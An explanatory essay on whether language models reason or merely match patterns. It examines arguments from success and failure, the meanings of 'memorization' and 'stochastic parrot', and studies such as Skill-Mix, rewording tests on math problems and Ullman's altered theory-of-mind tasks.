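# What the failure of memorization explanations shows about reasoning in language models

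## Two arguments about what language models do

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these programs to answer questions. Language models now answer many questions that people answer by thinking, from school arithmetic to research mathematics. Computer scientists, linguists and philosophers disagree about whether the models reason when they do so. The disagreement affects what people can trust such systems to do and how closely they need to supervise them, according to the introduction to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

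Much of the dispute over whether language models reason comes from two kinds of observation. Models get some things right that they could not have copied from their training text, which leads some people to conclude that they reason. Others conclude that the models only match patterns, because they get things wrong that a reasoner ought to get right.

A made-up example illustrates both inferences. A bakery sells 27 rolls in the morning and 35 in the afternoon. Asked for the day's total, a model answers 62. But if the baker counts in base 9, where the number written 10 comes right after 8, the correct answer is written 63, because seven plus five makes one nine with three left over. Researchers call this a counterfactual task, a familiar task with one rule changed so that the usual answer is wrong.

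If the model answers 63, an admirer will make the argument from success, which is that almost nobody writes about bakeries in base 9, so the model can hardly have seen the question before and must have worked the answer out. If it answers 62, a sceptic will make the argument from failure, which is that anyone who was really adding would have followed the new rule, so the model has just given the answer that usually goes with these words.

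A language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers feed it a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability, and the process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. This procedure doesn't determine how the network arrives at its predictions. The network could predict what follows "27 + 35 =" by recalling a stored copy of the sum or by doing the addition, and training rewards both equally.

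Developers then train the model further. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, points out in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that companies have hired people to write dialogues and possible answers. Human raters also compare answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. More recently, developers have added training on problems whose answers a program can check. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) emphasizes that predicting internet text is only one stage of training, and that models trained only that way behave quite unlike today's products.

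### The arguments in steps

Written out, the argument from success looks like this:

1. The model answers the base-9 question, and others like it, correctly.
2. A model that only retrieved stored text would not do so, because its training data held no copy or near copy of these questions.
3. So the retrieval of stored text does not explain the answers.
4. If retrieval does not explain them, reasoning does. (Here the argument moves from "this explanation fails" to "that one is true".)
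5. So the model reasons.

And the argument from failure:

1. The model answers the ordinary question correctly and the base-9 question wrongly.
2. A model that reached its answers by reasoning would get both right.
3. So reasoning does not explain its answers, the correct one included.
4. If reasoning does not explain them, pattern matching does. (The same move, in the other direction.)
5. So the model only matches patterns.

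Up to step 3, both arguments have a reasonable form: they reject a hypothesis because its prediction failed. One can still dispute the facts in premise 2. In the argument from success, that premise depends on there being no contamination, meaning that the training data did not include the test questions or close variants of them. In the argument from failure, it depends on a wrong answer showing a lack of competence, but people who can add in base 9 also make mistakes.

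Step 4 is different because no test result supports it. It is a claim that only two explanations are possible, and the two arguments use different pairs. The argument from success eliminates memorization, while the conclusion of the argument from failure is pattern matching, which means answering from a problem's resemblance to familiar ones without a procedure that covers the whole class. A model can do that without storing a copy of anything. Suppose it has learned the rule "in base 9, take the ordinary answer and add one". For the bakery this gives 63, which is right, and the rule works for any two-digit sum in which the right-hand digits make nine or more and the left-hand column does not overflow. For 21 and 34 it gives 56 instead of 55. Step 3 of each argument would then be true of the same model, which neither retrieved its answer nor reasoned in any sense that carries over to sums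 like 21 and 34.

### What "memorized" can mean

The word "memorization" covers at least four things. The narrowest is verbatim copying, where the bakery question and its answer appeared on some web page and the model reproduces them. This certainly happens with some text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) discusses work in which researchers extracted personal information from a language model's training data by prompting it, and in which larger models were more susceptible. If the base-9 question appeared nowhere in the training data, an answer of 63 is not memorized in this sense.

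A near copy is the same text with small changes, such as 27 apples before lunch and 35 after. A model that repeats the answer it stored for a near copy will be right when only the names differ, but wrong when the numbers do. For the base-9 question, the most likely near copy is the same question in base 10, whose answer is 62. This kind of memorization therefore predicts an answer of 62, so an answer of 63 also counts against it.

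Another kind of memorization is the stored template, a form of words with slots to fill. The chatbot ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, worked largely this way. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how one of its rules swapped the pronouns in a statement and put a stock phrase in front, so that "You hate me" came back as a question about why the user thought so. A template for the bakery problem would be "so many in the morning, so many in the afternoon, how many in all: add them". The template specifies which operation to perform, but something else has to do the addition, so an answer of 63 is at most half memorized.

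The last kind of memorization is learning a procedure, which here means adding the right-hand digits, carrying one when their sum reaches the base, and moving a column to the left. Schoolchildren memorize this procedure too, and nobody concludes that they can't add. A model that answers 63 by carrying at nine has memorized the procedure in this sense, and it has also reached the answer by steps that would work for any other sum.

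The same answer can thus count as memorized or not, depending on which sense of "memorized" is used. The argument from success requires one of the two narrow senses, a verbatim copy or a near copy, because its second premise is about copies in the training data. Someone who replies that the model has merely memorized how to add in different bases is using a wider sense, and has conceded most of what the admirer wanted to establish.

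### Reasoning and understanding

"Reasoning" also has several definitions. Under one, a system reasons if it reaches an answer by steps that depend on the structure of the problem and would carry over to new cases with that structure. A single answer of 63 is consistent with this kind of reasoning, but it is equally consistent with the add-one rule, and it would take longer sums, or sums in base 7, to tell the two apart. A stricter definition requires particular machinery, such as explicit symbols with variables and rules for combining them. Right answers alone can't establish that a model has this machinery, so researchers would also have to look inside the network. Some philosophers treat reasoning as a social practice in which people give one another reasons and answer for them, and getting every sum right would not be enough for a model to meet that definition.

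People often apply a further standard, likeness to human thought, without saying so. The question in Quanta Magazine is whether a language model reasons like humans or just produces text that looks like reasoning. This leaves out the possibility that a model reasons in a non-human way, which seems closer to Mitchell's own view. She calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and thinks researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it.

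The meanings of "understanding" differ even more. Some authors hold that a system understands something if it can use information about it flexibly, in new questions and combinations. Others require grounding, a connection between words and the things they stand for, or communicative intent, a speaker's intention to convey something. A model that calculated the bakery's takings correctly in every base would do well by the first standard. Its success would not show understanding by the other two, because it has never encountered rolls and doesn't intend to tell anyone about them. Bender's work belongs with the second group, and much of the confusion about her phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from reading it with the first group's definition in mind.

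### The stochastic parrot

The 2021 paper that coined "stochastic parrot", *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, relies mainly on an argument about training data, although people often use the phrase for the conclusion of the argument from failure. The argument about training data begins with *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller 2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. It claims that a system trained only on form, meaning the words as marks on a page, "has a priori no way to learn meaning". The 2021 paper restates the reasoning briefly. Languages pair form with meaning, a language model's training data contain only form, and so the model has no access to meaning. Because the claim is a priori, its premises include no test scores, high or low.

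Bender wrote the 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed it "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and is not the Melanie Mitchell interviewed in Quanta. Most of it is about the energy and money that ever larger models consume and the prejudices they absorb from web text. The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears in a passage about why machine text seems coherent to readers. The example is a series of questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, which GPT-3 produced from a prompt and which stays on topic. Bender and her colleagues attribute this apparent coherence to the way people read. Human speakers share common ground, intend to convey something, and keep track of what their listeners know. Readers rely on this so heavily that they form a partial picture of the writer even when they have no idea who wrote the text. A language model's text, they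 argue, has no intent, model of the world or model of the reader behind it, so the coherence comes from the reader. They describe the model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

The paper discusses test failures in one sentence. It says that no actual language understanding takes place when models perform language tasks, and that researchers can show this by removing the spurious cues that the systems exploit from the test data. This is a small argument from failure, but the paper immediately moves on to the theoretical argument, and its treatment of success shows that its thesis rests mainly on theory. It asks what anyone has learned if a large model can manipulate form well enough to "cheat its way through tests" of understanding. If passing a test can count as cheating, better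 scores cannot refute the thesis that models don't understand language.

That makes the thesis hard to refute, but it also limits what we can conclude from it about the bakery example. A pocket calculator has no communicative intent either, and it adds correctly. A model could likewise mean nothing by "63" and still have reached it by a general procedure for addition. The clause about a model of the world is the exception, because it can be read as a claim about what the network contains, which evidence from inside the network could support or undermine.

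Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a sentence-by-sentence reading of the passage, interprets that clause differently: the model refers to the ways people talk about the world and never to the state of the world itself. Connecting it to a live railway timetable would make it more useful but would change little about meaning, since the train's position would reach the model as more text. He has more trouble with the denial of any model of the reader's mind, because companies use human feedback to tune the text to an imagined reader. This is a fair worry, since the definition dates from before such training became standard. The 2021 paper partly answers it in a footnote on systems that steer a model's output towards certain styles or topics. There the authors deny that steering amounts to communicative intent, and they propose a test based on whether the system, or the organization that deploys it,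 is accountable for the truth of what it produces, rather than on what goes on in the model.

### What the authors claim for the phrase

Bender's later statements are mostly about meaning. Bender (2024) says the phrase "stochastic parrot" was coined "to evoke the way in which large language models, run as text synthesis machines," string forms together without reference to meaning. When people ask how they can know that she is not a stochastic parrot herself, she replies that she will not converse with people who do not take her humanity as an axiom. She presents this as a refusal of the comparison, and it leaves open whether some of what people do when they talk resembles what the models do.

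Bender makes a broader claim to general audiences. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* reports her view that these systems do not reason or create but put information together by probability. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. This cannot be literally true, since a random guesser would almost never answer 63. It makes better sense as the claim that nothing in the system aims at truth.

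Bender's most careful statement about reasoning is in a footnote to the 2026 article. She objects that claims about models' capabilities extrapolate from finite sets of test questions and lack support without a theory of how the system beats chance. Her alternative hypothesis is that the system models the distribution of word forms and repeatedly outputs likely next words, which the people testing it interpret as reasoning. She is right to ask for a theory, and the request applies to admirers and sceptics alike. Her alternative conflicts less with claims of reasoning than it seems to, because any language model outputs likely next words, and after a base-9 question "63" may well be the likely next word. The dispute is about how the network came to make it likely.

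In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) go further and also reject the vocabulary of failure. They write that a language model does not make "mistakes" and does not actually answer questions. If they are right, the argument from failure loses its first premise, as the argument from success does, because a wrong answer is a failure only if the model was answering a question.

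Margaret Mitchell returned to the phrase in a 2026 post whose title denies that AI is a stochastic parrot. She applies the phrase to language models, not to the larger AI systems that companies build around them. She also says that the models are not designed to repeat text verbatim, but use learned statistics to reproduce smaller spans of text that form a probable continuation. She uses the phrase to warn against assuming that a model has a human-like mechanism because its output seems human-like. The phrase therefore never meant that models look up stored answers, and showing that a model did not copy its answer is not enough to contradict her.

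### Seven claims under one label

Other people have used the phrase for other purposes. Singal, in *Here’s An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, recommends the work of the researcher David Manheim, who complained that people keep repeating the phrase without saying what the argument is, and who then tried to separate the possible arguments in a post on the website LessWrong. Manheim finds seven:

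1. Markovian: the model is nothing but a record of which words tend to follow which. He regards this as refuted for current models, though it was true of older ones.
2. Unreasoning: whatever the output looks like, the model lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning. He thinks this hard to defend as a blanket claim, but still open to someone who ties reasoning to a specific inner process.
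3. Optimization artifact: the apparent competence is a surface pattern left over from training, and it will collapse on unfamiliar inputs. He considers this the easiest of the seven to test, and weakening.
4. Frozen knowledge: the weights stay fixed after training, so the model cannot revise its beliefs. He answers that models adapt to what is in the prompt and that newer systems add external storage.
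5. Social-normative: reasoning requires someone who can answer for what they say. He allows that this may hold for those who accept the definition, but it then concerns the model's standing and says nothing of its abilities.
6. Teleological: reasoning requires goals, and a text predictor has none of its own. He thinks the evidence now goes against this if it is an empirical claim.
7. Spiritual: reasoning requires consciousness or some other ingredient that no computation supplies. No achievement by a machine could count against it.

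A Markov chain chooses its next state by probabilities that depend only on its present state. Any language model with a fixed window of text fits that description if the whole window counts as the state. Manheim's objection is to the idea of a table of frequencies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are 50,000^1,000 possible windows, or about 10^4,699, and no training data could fill such a table. The model has to handle almost every window by its similarity to others. This rules out lookup, but it does not show that the similarity lies in the structure of the problem. Manheim thinks the 2021 paper's sentence about stitching forms together describes a Markov chain. But the paper contrasts newer models with older "n-gram" models, which predicted each word from the few before it, so it is doubtful that the sentence was meant to describe a simple frequency table.

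Manheim thinks the paper mixes the second, third and fifth claims. The list has no separate entry for grounding, the link between words and things outside language, although the argument from form to meaning depends on it. A reader of his post also noticed this omission. The bakery question bears on some of these claims much more than others. An answer of 62 in base 9 is evidence for the third claim and gives some support to the second. An answer of 63 is evidence against the first and, if the result holds over many different sums, against the third. Neither answer is evidence for or against the fifth claim, the seventh, or the claim about grounding.

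## The case that success beyond memorization shows reasoning

The argument from success depends on its second premise, that a model which only retrieved stored text would not get such questions right. People have defended this premise by counting the possible questions to show that no store could hold all the answers, and by writing questions that nobody had asked before. The counting defence is older than today's language models and was a response to a thought experiment about a machine that talks sensibly but has no intelligence.

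### A table of every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block described this machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is finite, because people can type only so much in that time. Programmers could in principle write out all the conversations in which the partner's replies are sensible. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and sends back the next line. When the judge responds, it finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

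Block imagined a machine that would pass any test of fixed length by retrieval alone, which is a problem for the argument from success. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the machine produces it.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque replied that the machine could not exist. His main target was a related thought experiment by John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese gives fluent Chinese replies by following a book of instructions. Levesque thought both stories distract readers from asking what the book or table would have to be like. Nobody can describe a complete book for Chinese, so he replaced Chinese with addition.

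A person who cannot add sits in a room with Book A and receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and after the twentieth number finds the correct sum. Each number can take 10^10 values, so there are (10^10)^20 = 10^200 possible lists, and the book needs an entry for each. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, well above the usual estimate of around 10^80 for the observable universe. Even with 10^100 atoms, each atom would have to hold 10^100 entries.

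A partial table wouldn't work either. Levesque assumed that engineers at the time could build a table of at most about 10^20 entries, and the probability that a table of that size contains a randomly chosen list is 10^-180. A single correct answer to a random list is therefore enough to rule out the table.

Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits. It also has instructions for using the table to add a column of twenty digits and carry the surplus into the next column. Levesque says that someone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

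Levesque then looks for a cleverer way to fake addition. Book C relies on a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10^20 entries, and the person works through the list of twenty numbers by consulting the device repeatedly. Levesque counts this as addition too, since it amounts to ordinary column addition with 10^10 "digits" instead of ten. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the person would consult the device once, and Levesque would not call that addition. He treats the two cases differently because the method for twenty numbers extends easily to any list. He calls any procedure "addition" if it takes the numbers apart, combines the partial results, uses no other source of information, and works for lists of any length or needs only trivial changes to do so.

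The argument very strongly excludes a table, but it is less decisive about what replaces it. Suppose someone's copy of Book B has a misprint that gives the wrong result whenever a column, with its carry, comes to 150 or more. Twenty random digits add up to 90 on average and the carry is usually about nine, so totals that high are rare. This person would get more than 999 out of every 1,000 random lists right but fail on a list of twenty numbers made up entirely of nines. A test on random lists shows that the person is computing something, but the tester has to choose unusual lists to find out whether the computation works for every list.

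Levesque extends his conclusion to Chinese, arguing that if nobody can fake sums of twenty numbers, it is ludicrous to suppose that anyone could fake an unrestricted conversation. This step is weaker because a remark, unlike a sum, can have many acceptable answers. A reply such as "How did that make you feel?" suits countless remarks, so a store of replies could need far fewer entries than there are possible conversations. Levesque accepts that simple tricks work when the conversation is limited enough. To use the counting argument on language, researchers needed a task with many possible questions and strict conditions on the answer.

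### Skills in new combinations

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) treats understanding a text as using several skills at once. In its example sentence, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To understand the sentence, a reader has to resolve the pronoun, follow the word "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. The theory assumes that each passage calls for a small set of skills drawn at random from a long list.

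Possible sets of skills quickly outnumber the passages in any training corpus. With 10,000 skills, there are about 4 × 10^14 ways to choose four. A model that can handle even a tenth of these sets must handle many that never appeared in its training data.

The theory also gives a reason to expect such a model. It starts from scaling laws, which are based on measurements of how a model's prediction error on new text falls as developers enlarge the model and its training data. Some error always remains because a writer could have continued the text in several ways. The rest of the error roughly halves each time both the model and the data grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that this reducible error tracks how often the model would get comprehension questions about a passage wrong.

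Suppose a model fails on a small share of passages. Each passage uses a random set of skills, so the failures cannot be concentrated on a large number of skills, and most skills must occur mainly in passages the model handles well. If the passages are joined two at a time, and a joined passage counts as wrong when either half is wrong, the error rate at most doubles. The skills in a joined passage can be regrouped into pairs, so a model with half the original error has at least the same guarantee for pairs of skills that the original model had for single skills. Another tenfold enlargement, which halves the error again, extends the guarantee to sets of four.

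This is a striking result for such simple mathematics, but much of it comes from the assumptions. The theory assumes the scaling law, by which models do better on unseen text as they scale, and translates that improvement into a claim about combinations of skills. Real skills may also occur together less randomly than the theory assumes. Arora and Goyal deliberately leave open what it means to combine two skills, so the theory doesn't explain how a network does it.

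Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned the idea into a test in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They listed 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor, red herring and *modus ponens* (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, they picked k skills and one topic at random and asked the model for a short text on the topic that illustrates all k skills. The text could have at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence had to illustrate more than one skill. When the researchers took the test themselves with four skills, they needed more than seven minutes per answer on average.

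GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, earned full marks on 94% of two-skill combinations, 52% of four-skill ones and 29% of six-skill ones. Full marks required text that showed every skill, stayed on topic, made sense and was the right length. Most of the other models scored close to zero with just three skills, including some that had done well on public leaderboards. Xwin-LM-70B had just overtaken GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a popular test, yet it earned full marks on only 9% of four-skill combinations. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained some of these models on material resembling the leaderboard tests. Such training would help little on Skill-Mix, which generates its questions at random from lists that are mostly secret.

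The researchers then estimated how many of GPT-4's successes could have had a precedent in the training data. They made the test harder for this purpose. They dropped the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned its name. With 84 skills left, there are about 3 billion combinations of five skills and a topic. Their calculation uses three quantities, which they estimated from a public collection of training text called RedPajama:

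- The average frequency of a skill is at most 0.0144.
- The average frequency of a topic is at most 0.0022.
- The corpus has at most 5 × 10^10 sentences.

If skills and topics occur independently, a given combination of five skills and a topic appears in the corpus at most about 0.07 times on average (0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 5 × 10^10). The corpus can therefore contain at most about 7% of the combinations, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the corpus, about two fifths of its successes would be on combinations that never appeared there. The paper claims, more cautiously, that more than one third were.

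| Skills combined | Average appearances in the corpus, at most | GPT-4's rate of full marks on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% |

The calculation shows that nearly all the successes with six skills must use combinations that are not in the corpus, but it proves nothing for four skills, because the corpus could contain every combination of four several times.

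The five-skill result leaves almost no margin for error. Yu and colleagues checked that skills occur independently only for pairs, and figures of speech plausibly cluster in speeches and advertisements. If clustering made five-skill combinations twice as common as the calculation assumes, the corpus could account for all of GPT-4's successes. The same would be true if GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published, were twice the size of RedPajama. The six-skill result could hold even if the calculation were off by a factor of about fifty.

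Another weakness of that result is the small number of cases. The researchers tested 100 combinations for each number of skills and seem to have obtained the harder scores by setting aside those with common skills. On average that would leave about 39 combinations of five skills and 32 of six, so the two percentages would represent roughly five and three successes. Each success was also the best of three attempts. GPT-4 itself did the grading, although the researchers checked samples of its grading and found that human graders disagreed with one another considerably.

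Yu and colleagues say the result goes beyond "stochastic parrots", by which they mean that the model correctly used combinations of skills and topic it had not seen in training. By that definition they have a reasonable case, at least for combinations of six skills. Bender and her co-authors defined the phrase differently, and their claim about meaning does not depend on whether a combination is new.

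The result also does not show how GPT-4 combined the skills. In one of its texts, a boasting duellist compares his certain victory to a falling object, infers that he is nimble because most famous duellists are, and blames any defeat on the uneven ground. Each part mainly demonstrates a different skill. A writer could produce this text by recalling a familiar pattern for each skill, filling in words about duelling and smoothing the transitions. That is not copying, and keeping the text sensible takes some ability, but it is quite different from solving a problem in which each step depends on the one before.

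### Questions written for the occasion

A researcher who can't do such a calculation can still make up a question and trust that it is new. The best-known early example is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a report by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research on their conversations with an early version of GPT-4. They could not see the model's training data and assumed it might include any published test. So they asked for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. They also removed the horn from the code for a unicorn, and the model put it back in the right place.

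"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" included GPT-4's rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes as informal evidence, and it impressed many readers. GPT-4 had probably not memorized a rhyming version. But the proof goes back to Euclid and appears in countless textbooks, so only the combination with verse was new. The example shows that the model could adapt familiar material, but not that it could have found the proof.

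Psychologists have used new questions more systematically. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review tests of whether models can keep track of what other people believe. In the standard test, someone puts an object in one place, leaves, and does not see another person move it. A child who understands false beliefs expects the first person to look in the old place. GPT-4 did as well as people on published versions, but critics attributed this to the tests appearing in its training data. In a later study by Michal Kosinski, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tests by hand, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. (A similar claim about letter-string analogies, such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?", led to a long dispute.) New tests rule out a copied answer. But the stories share a plot that psychologists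 have described in hundreds of papers, and a model could have learned that people in such plots look in the old place.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) reply to the objection from memorization that models generalize robustly from their training data. They rely on experiments in which researchers knew exactly what was in the network's training data.

Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as they do on a clock, so that three hours after eleven o'clock is two o'clock. They trained it on some pairs of numbers and tested it on others. At first it answered every training question correctly but did badly on the rest, as expected if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also answered the new questions well. The researchers found that it had developed a general method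 and then lost the parts that stored answers.

In the other experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which has far too many possible games for the network to store. Every game begins with one of four moves, and in one version the researchers left all games with a particular first move out of the training data. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the network played equally well in those games.

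These experiments are better evidence against memorization than any conversation with a chatbot, because the researchers knew what was in the training data. The modular addition network is especially useful because it memorized at one time and used a general method at another, with different scores. But both networks were small and learned only one task. They show that training on prediction can produce a general method, but not whether ChatGPT used one for any particular question. In the Othello experiment, the games that the researchers left out of training also share many local arrangements of discs with the training games, so a large collection of local rules might work on them without a grasp of the whole board. Goldstein and Levinstein say that models "do not simply use shallow heuristics", but success on unseen games is not enough to establish that.

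The experiments do answer a common argument against reasoning in language models, that a system trained only to predict the next word cannot do anything more sophisticated. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing some physics helps a system predict the text of a physics book. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, which favours only survival and reproduction but has led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. They also complain that sceptics treat failures as decisive and dismiss successes as memorization, despite growing evidence that models generalize beyond their training data. The complaint is fair up to a point, but answering it fully would require knowing, for each success, whether the model had generalized and how far.

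### Rewording the question

Researchers can also start from a question that the model may have seen and change it. In January 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in eleven languages, in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. The models they studied normally write out their working before they answer, but still got some problems right when the researchers suppressed the working. The models had either computed those answers internally, which the paper calls latent reasoning, or remembered them.

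To separate these explanations, the researchers took the problems that a model had answered correctly without any working in at least one of ten attempts. They wrote two new versions of each problem, one reworded so that the answer stayed the same and one with a single number changed so that the answer should change. They reasoned that a model relying on memory might fail on the reworded problem and would tend to give the old answer to the problem with the new number.

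In English, the largest model, with 32 billion weights, answered 81% of the reworded problems correctly without written working and 99% with it. On the problems with a changed number, it gave the old answer 32% of the time without working and 20% with it. These last two figures somewhat overstate memorization, because about a tenth of the edits did not change the right answer. The researchers concluded that the models partly memorize, but that their robustness to rewording is converging evidence of "genuine reasoning processes".

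A model's robustness to rewording is evidence against its having memorized the exact wording. It gives little evidence about whether the model is recalling a near copy of the problem, since a near copy can supply the right answer as long as the numbers stay the same. Changing a number is therefore a more useful test, but the measure counts only how often the model repeats the old answer. A model that gives a different wrong answer passes along with one that solves the new problem.

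The choice of problems makes the figures harder to interpret. A model that solves a problem in one of ten attempts may well miss it in the next ten, even with the same wording. Some errors on the reworded problems may therefore not come from memorization, and the shortfall from 100% may overstate how much the models depend on the wording. The old answer also counted as returned if it appeared in any of ten attempts, which may exaggerate how much the models remember.

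On harder problems, from a demanding American competition, Liu and colleagues found almost no sign that the models formed the answer before they wrote it out. For the smallest model in English, the paper's score for latent reasoning fell from 0.38 on the school problems to 0.03. The models could still be reasoning on the harder problems, because written working can be reasoning too. But the evidence for hidden computation is strongest on easy, widely published problems, where memorization is also most likely, and these are the problems the rewording test examined.

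### New mathematics

Competition problems are harder to memorize, since organizers write new ones every year. Keller and Eisenmann report that language models performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Still, olympiad problems have known solutions, and familiar techniques usually solve them. Research mathematics could provide clearer evidence, because a model can't retrieve a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved.

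If a company published several hundred mathematical manuscripts by a model, many with proofs in Lean, outsiders could verify those proofs without taking the company's word for them. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. People would still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and that the result is new and worth having.

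Claims that a proof is new need particular care, because the proof may already exist in an obscure paper that was available to the model but unknown to its users. In October 2025, for example, people announced that a model had solved several problems posed by Paul Erdős, when it had found published solutions. Verifying a proof in Lean does not show that it is new, because a copied proof also passes.

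If specialists then confirmed that even a few dozen of the imagined results were correct and new, that would rule out copied answers more convincingly than a rhyming proof or a reworded school problem can. It would also rule out a fair amount of what people mean by shallow pattern matching, because a long proof fails if a single necessary step is wrong. Levesque's argument about sums applies to these proofs too. A model that chose blindly among 50 possible moves at each of 200 steps would face about 10^340 sequences, so something must guide the search.

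A proof the model had not memorized would still leave open what guided the search for it. A system can generate many attempts and keep only those that a checker accepts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 5,000 independent attempts will produce at least one valid proof more than 99% of the time. A mathematician who finds a proof once in a thousand tries has a different ability from one who finds it every time, even though the proofs are equally valid. To tell which one a model resembles, readers need to know how many attempts it made, how many failed, and what the people and programs around it contributed.

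## The case that failures show pattern matching

A mistake is weak evidence that a model used a particular method unless that method would produce it. On the bakery sum in base 9, where the correct answer is 63, a model that adds digit by digit and sometimes slips should give varied wrong answers, such as 53 when it drops the carried one or perhaps 64 when it miscounts. A model that repeats the familiar base-10 answer will give 62. If nearly all of a model's wrong answers over a hundred such sums matched the base-10 totals, that would be good evidence of pattern matching, because careless addition would produce more varied errors.

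This is the strongest form of the argument from failure, and it does not require the model to fail often. But someone who adds correctly and overlooks the words "in base 9" also answers 62. The error shows that the changed rule had no effect on the answer, but it does not show whether the model recalled 62 or calculated it.

Reports of failure often group together three findings that support the claim of pattern matching to very different degrees. A lower score on altered questions means only that the alteration made them harder for the model, and larger numbers or an extra step also make questions harder for people who are reasoning. A score at chance, the level expected from guessing, suggests that the model could not use the relevant information in that test. But if the model were matching patterns, it should score below chance when the familiar answer is wrong. On questions with two possible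 answers, a model that always gave the familiar one would get none right, instead of the half expected from guessing. Only a specific wrong answer, predicted in advance from the familiar pattern, is direct evidence that the model followed the pattern.

### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. In one classic test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. A child with a theory of mind expects her to believe that the bag is full of chocolate.

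Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of models. Those published before 2020 solved almost none. GPT-3.5 solved 90%, which he compared to the performance of seven-year-olds, and GPT-4 solved 95%. He inferred that an ability like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving language skills. He argued that either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or psychologists must reconsider what the tests have been measuring in children.

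The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He took two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and altered each in four ways. One was the story of the bag. The other was a version of the test with a moved object, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and John comes back. Each alteration gave the character a reason to hold the right belief, or at least removed the reason for the wrong one.

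Ullman then measured the probability that the model assigned to each completion of two sentences. One was about belief ("She believes that the bag is full of"). The other was about what Sam loves eating, given her delight at finding the bag, or, in the cat story, where the character will look for the cat.

| Alteration | Wrong answer, belief sentence | Wrong answer, other sentence |
|---|---|---|
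| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is inside | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

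In 15 of the 16 cases, the model assigned more than half the probability to the wrong answer. Each story offers only two plausible answers, so any mistake is the one Ullman expected. The evidence is therefore how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer, and its results on the belief sentences are far from what guessing would produce.

The question about Mark is the most telling because it requires only recognizing that Mark knows where he put the cat, not any knowledge of plastic bags or telephone calls. Ullman reasoned that a model that had only learned the usual plot would give the same answer for both men. The model did so with near certainty when the sentence was about Mark's belief. But when the sentence was about where Mark would look, it gave the box a probability of 43%, so a single fixed habit does not fully explain its answers.

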